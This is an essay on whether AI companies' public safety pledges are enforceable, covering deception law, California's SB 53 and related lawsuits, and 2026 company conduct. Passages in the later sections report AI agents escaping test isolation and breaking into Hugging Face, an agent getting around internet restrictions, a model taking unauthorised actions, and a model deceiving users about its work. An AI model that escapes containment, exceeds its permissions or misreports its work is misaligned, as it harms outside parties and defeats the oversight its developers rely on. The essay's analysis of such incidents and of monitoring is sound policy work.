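Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said someone came to his door in Oklahoma with a subpoena for every message and document about OpenAI's governance and investors. He said the company was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small non-profit that had campaigned for California's law, also received a subpoena. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

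Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and Johnston joked that he wished Musk funded the Midas Project. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask about a connection to Musk but doesn't explain why it needed to know which journalists and politicians the Midas Project had talked to.

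Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who knew OpenAI well. Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former board member, complained of "dishonesty and intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a broad subpoena takes time and legal help that a small group can barely spare. If such demands lead monitors to investigate less, or sources to stop talking to them, broken pledges are less likely to be detected.

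### What AI companies have lost

There is no clear public case of an AI company losing customers, funding or valuation because it broke a safety pledge. Google suffered no visible commercial penalty for publishing a model card late, and nobody has shown that OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic lost money over the pledges they missed or withdrew. According to Gallagher, around the time Anthropic withdrew its pledge, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year.

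A loss would be hard to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they disappointed their critics, so they had no daily share price to examine. Their sales were also growing so fast that losing a few customers would have made no visible difference. Even for a listed company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, other news can obscure any effect on the share price. Fortune reported the missing model card on 9 April 2025, the day American shares rose by more than 9% because President Trump had paused new tariffs.

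But the loss may be small. A business that has built its software around one AI model has to rewrite and retest that software before switching, whereas a restaurant chain's customers can easily eat somewhere else. The people whom a dangerous model might harm are often not customers, so they cannot respond by buying less.

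## When a public promise becomes enforceable in law

A court or regulator can penalize a company for breaking a public promise even if its customers stay. Such a promise is rarely a contract, so it usually becomes enforceable in one of two other ways. Deception law forbids companies from misleading people, including through voluntary statements. Some newer AI laws require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

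### How privacy policies became enforceable

American websites began posting privacy policies in the 1990s, partly to head off regulation. Customers who sued over broken privacy promises usually lost, because courts tended to read the policies as general statements rather than contracts, or because the customers could not show they had lost money.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had more success because it can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of breaking a promise not to share members' information without permission. GeoCities settled without admitting wrongdoing.

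*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, describes how such cases turned voluntary policies into rules that companies had to follow. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, but lawyers studied the settlements to advise other companies, much as they would court rulings. The FTC also moved beyond explicit promises. When the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who used its Prozac reminder service, the agency argued that the company's assurances of privacy had been deceptive because it had not taken suitable precautions.

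Revising a policy did not always protect a company from its earlier promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised not to share customers' information, rented it to marketers anyway, and then rewrote the policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC argued that Gateway could not fairly apply the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. This argument is harder to use against an AI company that drops a safety pledge, because Gateway's customers had handed over their information in reliance on the promise. Hardly anyone gave Anthropic anything in return for its promise to pause, except perhaps employees who joined because of it.

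Deception law had a gap, because a company that published no privacy policy could not break one. California closed it with a law that took effect in 2004 and required commercial websites that collected Californians' personal information to post a policy and follow it. California's AI law takes the same approach.

The FTC has also brought deception cases against AI companies. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order and wait for the company to violate it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order issued after it broke earlier promises about privacy.

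The FTC would also have to show that a safety pledge mattered to consumers. People may well choose a chatbot because of what its maker says about their personal data, but they are less likely to choose one because its maker has promised to pause training a future model.

### Vague assurances and factual claims

Courts excuse puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued an American health insurer over its statements about the importance of obeying the law and its procedures for doing so. The government had since barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some of its Medicare plans because of serious failures, and its share price had fallen. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, calling the statements in the company's code of ethics a textbook example of puffery and finding the others too generic for investors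 to rely on.

An AI company that says it takes safety seriously could probably use the same defence. OpenAI could probably use it too if a customer sued over its mission of benefiting humanity.

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) concerned more specific statements. Nike had responded to criticism of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to universities, which said that the workers were protected from abuse and that their pay complied with local law. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the state's consumer protection laws. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, in which the US Constitution protects speakers even when they get facts wrong.

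California's Supreme Court ruled against Nike by four votes to three, holding that a company can be liable if it makes false or misleading factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without resolving the main question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its claims were true.

The two cases arose under different laws, but they suggest that a company takes a greater legal risk when it describes its conduct than when it declares its values. A statement such as "We test our models in isolated environments" may be false on the day the company publishes it. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because it is deceptive only if the company does not intend to keep it when it makes the promise. Anthropic's change of mind in 2026 did not by itself make its pause promise deceptive,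 and a critic would have to show that the company had never meant to pause.

Activists can no longer easily bring a case like Kasky's. Since 2004, a private person who sues under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. This requirement does not apply to the state's attorney general.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

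| Duty | What the developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Post a framework explaining, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally | The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards |
| Comply | Follow the framework | Vague wording makes a breach hard to prove |
| Justify changes | Publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Nobody has to approve the change |
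| Report on models | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model | It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security |
| Be truthful | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Report incidents | Tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days | The definition is narrow |

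The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of several ways, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and those penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity and the evidence that could emerge in court would probably worry the company more than the fine.

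The law leaves so much to developers on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers' technical expertise to design safeguards, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Legislators therefore do not have to guess which tests will make sense in two years. But a careless company can write an undemanding framework and comply with it.

SB 53 also does little to prevent revisions. In the worked example, a company with a 10% chance of detection breaks its pledge quietly because that costs 2 on average, compared with 4 for revising the pledge and 6 for keeping it. Suppose the law adds a fine of 30 to the 20 the company already loses if caught. A quiet breach then costs 5 on average, so the company revises the pledge instead. The public learns about the change and the reasons for it, but still doesn't get what the company first promised.

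New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Ziosi says SB 53 inspired a similar framework in Illinois. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks regardless of their own policies. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

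### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in at least three cases in 2026, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in the Romanian magazine Capital that relays a Fortune report. Such an accusation has no legal force unless the attorney general acts on it.

The accusation in February concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework appeared to require. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-term autonomy. Under SB 53, a California court could now overrule OpenAI's reading of the framework, which nobody outside the company could do before.

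The later accusations concern a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. Under it, OpenAI would assess each new model in four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each category would receive a tier from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. The Midas Project found no published tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

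OpenAI again denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements.

This answer works better for cybersecurity than for loss of control. OpenAI publicly placed Astra at the highest cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, so outsiders at least know how dangerous OpenAI considers the model's hacking. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI discusses whether people can direct the model and describes a system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour in real time. Capital reports the Midas Project's complaint that, without a tier for loss of control, outsiders cannot tell whether these are the safeguards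 the framework requires.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If so, it could have followed its framework and still breached SB 53's separate duty to summarise its risk assessments, depending on how much detail the summary must include. A court would have to decide both points, and none has done so.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and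 a previously unknown security flaw.

California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most categories of incident the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which counts only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

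The state therefore turned mainly to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains one claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, although the state can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful.

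The unfair competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. California alleges that the company assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The state says OpenAI removed or left out safeguards during testing, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI's own account is that it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later.

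OpenAI had also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. California argues that the company misled people by combining such warnings with assurances that it had suitable safeguards. The warnings may also help the state by suggesting that OpenAI knew of the danger. A risk statement is not a promise, but a court can treat it as evidence that the company should have foreseen a later harm.

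The public nuisance claim does not depend on a misleading statement. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangered anyone whose computers were connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighed the social value of unsafe tests. A win on this claim alone would show that a company can be liable for dangerous conduct whether or not it made a safety pledge.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They still make an assurance of constant oversight harder to defend, but how much harder depends on when OpenAI gave the assurance and how serious the incidents were.

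OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, though California accuses it of withholding information. Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in July that its models had broken out of their test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But sharing a technical problem with other laboratories does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about how well it was handling its own.

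The state's deception case is probably strongest where it can quote a specific assurance. A claim of "constant oversight" is either true or false, like Nike's claims about pay. OpenAI might argue that broader talk of strong safeguards is puffery, or that nobody chose ChatGPT because of how the company tested unreleased models. California does not have to prove that any particular customer relied on the statements, but it must show that they were likely to deceive people.

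Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had already promised better controls and more isolated testing after the Hugging Face incident. A court order could therefore turn promises that OpenAI could revise into binding duties.

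The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. That is far below the maximum penalty under SB 53, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million.

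No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

OpenAI also faces separate deception suits from eight state attorneys general, filed on 14 October. They allege that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though the product's design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into the product. These suits fit deception law better than California's does, because the people allegedly misled were using the product at issue.

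### The federal inquiry and OpenAI's mission

The FTC is also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The agency can challenge a deceptive safety claim without a new AI law, but opening an inquiry does not mean that it has found such a claim.

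Officials have more power over OpenAI's mission than over most companies' ideals, because OpenAI began as a charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charitable assets, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional business. In October 2025 the attorneys general and OpenAI agreed on conditions. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release. The California agreement is binding, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

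These terms give officials something more definite to enforce than the mission itself. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the start, so largely the same people enforced the mission and ran the business. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, saying it did not adequately protect the mission, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The committee's power to stop releases also helped little in July, because the agents escaped during testing.

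### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to choose its words more carefully than one that publishes a safety policy, because under American securities law it can be liable for a materially false or misleading statement in its prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus that Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

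Anthropic describes developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity as its "Company Purpose". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company tells investors it cannot assure them it will achieve this purpose, and that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks may not succeed. Anthropic also acknowledges that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgment, and that its safeguards may prove inadequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

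Anthropic's warnings to investors that its safeguards might fail do not contradict the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which the company promises to follow procedures but not that they will work. Every company that sells shares lists its risks, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic intends. They do make it legally harder for an investor to claim later that the company had promised the safeguards would not fail.

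Other passages are more relevant to whether Anthropic would accept a commercial loss for safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". In the same draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending uncertain. thezvi concludes from the public version that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This conclusion is consistent with the February 2026 rewrite, in which the company stopped promising to pause alone.

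Anthropic also warned investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company that sees its safety positions as a financial risk has a reason to soften them, though Anthropic may only have meant that it expects to keep them and be harmed for it.

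New shareholders will have little power to enforce Anthropic's safety promises or to overturn them. According to thezvi, the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. This protects the company from investors who want it to drop an expensive pledge, but only as long as the founders want to keep the pledge.

### How liability changes what companies promise

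Much of SB 53 came from companies' voluntary pledges. The law calls for danger thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, all of which developers had already described in their frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, partly because it would formalise practices that the company and several rivals already followed. Kaplan's later complaint that Anthropic's commitments had not led to legislation therefore seems too pessimistic, although nothing in SB 53 requires a company to pause.

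By contrast, modest voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation in the pre-emption experiments. The pledges may have weakened the law as well as encouraging it. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill, and he later signed the narrower SB 53. Without company frameworks to copy, legislators might have written stricter rules or passed nothing.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI had a reputation to repair after the intrusion, and the rule would also bind its competitors, but it was still asking for a legal duty to prevent the kind of failure that had just embarrassed it.

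Liability can also lead companies to promise less. After losing in California's Supreme Court, Nike withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002, citing the ruling. Critics had fewer statements to check until Nike began publishing such reports again in 2005, two years after it settled the case.

AI developers can limit their liability less conspicuously by keeping ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a "voluntary framework", and it wrote the much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would probably not violate the legal framework. Lying about the breach would still be legally risky, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

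The document a company writes to comply with the law can be stronger in some respects than its voluntary one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a separate category for loss of control, which its Preparedness Framework apparently lacks. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight, so the law may have led OpenAI to add the category.

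SB 53 can therefore require a company to discuss a danger, but not to promise to do much about it. Legislators could only remove the advantage of promising less by setting minimum safeguards themselves, as the European Union has begun to do, and some of those safeguards would be out of date within a few years.

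## Public warnings and costly restraint at AI companies

AI companies warned about their technology years before any law required them to discuss its dangers. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not say what their companies would do about this risk, so releasing a more powerful model would not have contradicted the statement.

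At least one signatory, Amodei, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Critics can still quote a company's warnings against it. In late September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. In the motion, which Mowshowitz quotes, Uthmeier relied on OpenAI's admission that its technology might threaten human survival, and described the company as asking the government to restrain it. He invited Altman to support the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down". OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

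This resembles entrapment, but a warning is harder for critics to use against a company than a pledge is. A warning can support almost any demand, from a testing requirement to a complete halt, so the company can repeat it and propose whichever remedy it prefers.

### From warning to slowdown

Amodei's warnings became more specific during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) said that humanity was about to gain almost unimaginable power and that it was unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to use it. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

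By September he wanted the industry to slow down. His stated reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

On 30 November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This sounds like the pause promise the company had dropped in February, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice in time.

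Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also called for guardrails that day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that they gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

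### The promise of outside evaluators

Amodei's September essay also contained a pledge that outsiders could check. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day.

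Such evaluators would make it harder for a company to break its other pledges quietly, but the company could still revise them openly as easily as before.

Anthropic acted on the promise within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove certain information, such as customers' data and details of its models' design. METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the decision.

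METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so the promise extended an existing relationship. METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Others carry out narrower reviews, and those with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's permission to publish.

A team of six may also be too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, who expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and suggests watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

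OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Goodfire is examining what happens inside models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

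These are useful projects with credible partners, but each covers specific questions for a limited time. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly, according to NPR. OpenAI said no standards for such work existed yet.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI may have done everything it promised in the accord, but by December it had kept only part of the pledge Altman made in September. Anthropic had come closer, though Mowshowitz thinks neither company has provided full employee-like access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

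### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had already accepted a large cost to keep a published limit. Since 2024 it had let selected government agencies use Claude for some purposes that its general rules forbade, such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance. In 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

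By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic had narrowed its objections to two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon gave the company until 27 February to drop those objections.

Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued the government and told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue.

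In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. These early rulings did not settle whether the government had acted legally.

Few cases test the two schools' predictions as well as this one. Anthropic's limits were in force, and keeping them was expensive. It could also have changed them easily, because it had changed its rules for government customers before and this customer was asking it to do so again. In the worked example, the company would have revised the pledge.

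Amodei cited Anthropic's earlier terms, saying that its contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two uses. But he also argued that AI was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He might have refused for those reasons even without a published rule.

Giving in would also have harmed Anthropic in ways that the simple model leaves out. Many of its employees had joined because of its principles, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its position. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the deadline. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, but it may have expected some customers to approve of its refusal.

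In the same week, Anthropic dropped its pause promise because stopping would achieve little if competitors continued. That argument could also have justified giving in to the Pentagon, since another supplier was ready to take Anthropic's place. Anthropic may have treated the two cases differently because it considered some uses wrong regardless of what its rivals did, but judged a pause by its effect on the whole industry. The Pentagon's demand was also immediate, while a pause was still hypothetical.

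### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra followed a written pledge more closely. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It halted only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, initially to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

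OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework called for the company to stop developing a model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI used the framework's levels to explain its decisions, so the framework probably influenced them. Staff did not have to persuade managers that a model this good at hacking needed special treatment, because the company had already said so.

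But OpenAI stopped only part of the work, and it began rewriting the framework in the same month. The release started less than four weeks after OpenAI first warned about the Critical level. Restricting the hacking features may have cost OpenAI some sales, but it could still sell the model for all other uses.

The company also had reasons to be careful that were unrelated to the framework. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and a second intrusion by a stronger model would have brought more lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Even the Critical label had some commercial value, since customers could see from it how capable Astra was.

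### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also paused training twice that summer and autumn. In August it announced a two-week suspension of reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around the company's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

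The Preparedness Framework ties safeguards mainly to what a model can do, so it did not clearly require a pause after an escape. The incidents explain these pauses more directly, since OpenAI had learned that it could not reliably contain its agents, and continuing would have risked another attack on an outside organisation. OpenAI has not said how much the pauses cost, but they left expensive equipment unavailable for planned work.

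Anthropic did much the same, although its old promise to pause was no longer in force. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The two companies had different pledges but responded similarly to similar incidents, which suggests that the incidents influenced their responses more than the pledges did.

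OpenAI's problems led it to set itself a more ambitious standard. Soon after the September pause, it published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough to train. According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines call for senior leaders to approve training, for staff to record dissent, and for the company to be able to pause a run or return to an earlier version. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it did not yet know how to make one as rigorous as those in aviation. The guidelines are a clear example of aspirational talk, but critics can now ask OpenAI to explain itself if it starts a major run without a convincing case.

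### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Astra was more deceptive about what it had or had not done for users. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

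Jain's explanation was about these test results, not any earlier public promise. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want software that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so a company with no safety policy might have made the same choice.

OpenAI gave up a launch just after Anthropic had taken the lead with Claude Opus 5.5, which probably hurt it commercially. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. It lost time and some of its investment, but not the whole project.

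Altman also made the decision less useful as a precedent by calling it normal. If he had said a safety pledge required OpenAI to cancel the model, critics could have demanded that it cancel the next deceptive model too. He instead described the decision as a judgment about product quality, which leaves the company free to decide differently next time.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, nine months after removing its pause promise. It moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress on safety and security by January.

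Amodei described this and several related measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wanted. One was a 14-day wait before using a newly trained advanced model to help build more capable successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The old pledge therefore cannot explain the delay, unless it shaped Anthropic's habits before the company removed it. Amodei's September call for a slowdown is a likelier influence.

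Amodei said that six weeks was substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were following, including senior technical leaders. Moving senior engineers is harder to fake than changing a date on a private schedule. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

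Investors had known about the delay for a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus of 26 October, saying it wanted to protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic also warned that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Preventing theft makes the world safer if the thieves would misuse the model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would have had a reason to prevent theft even without safety concerns.

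The public announcement did not visibly hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds were due to buy the shares at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The same blogger argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. He still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's researchers may be able to check the dates and the 14-day wait, but Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will.

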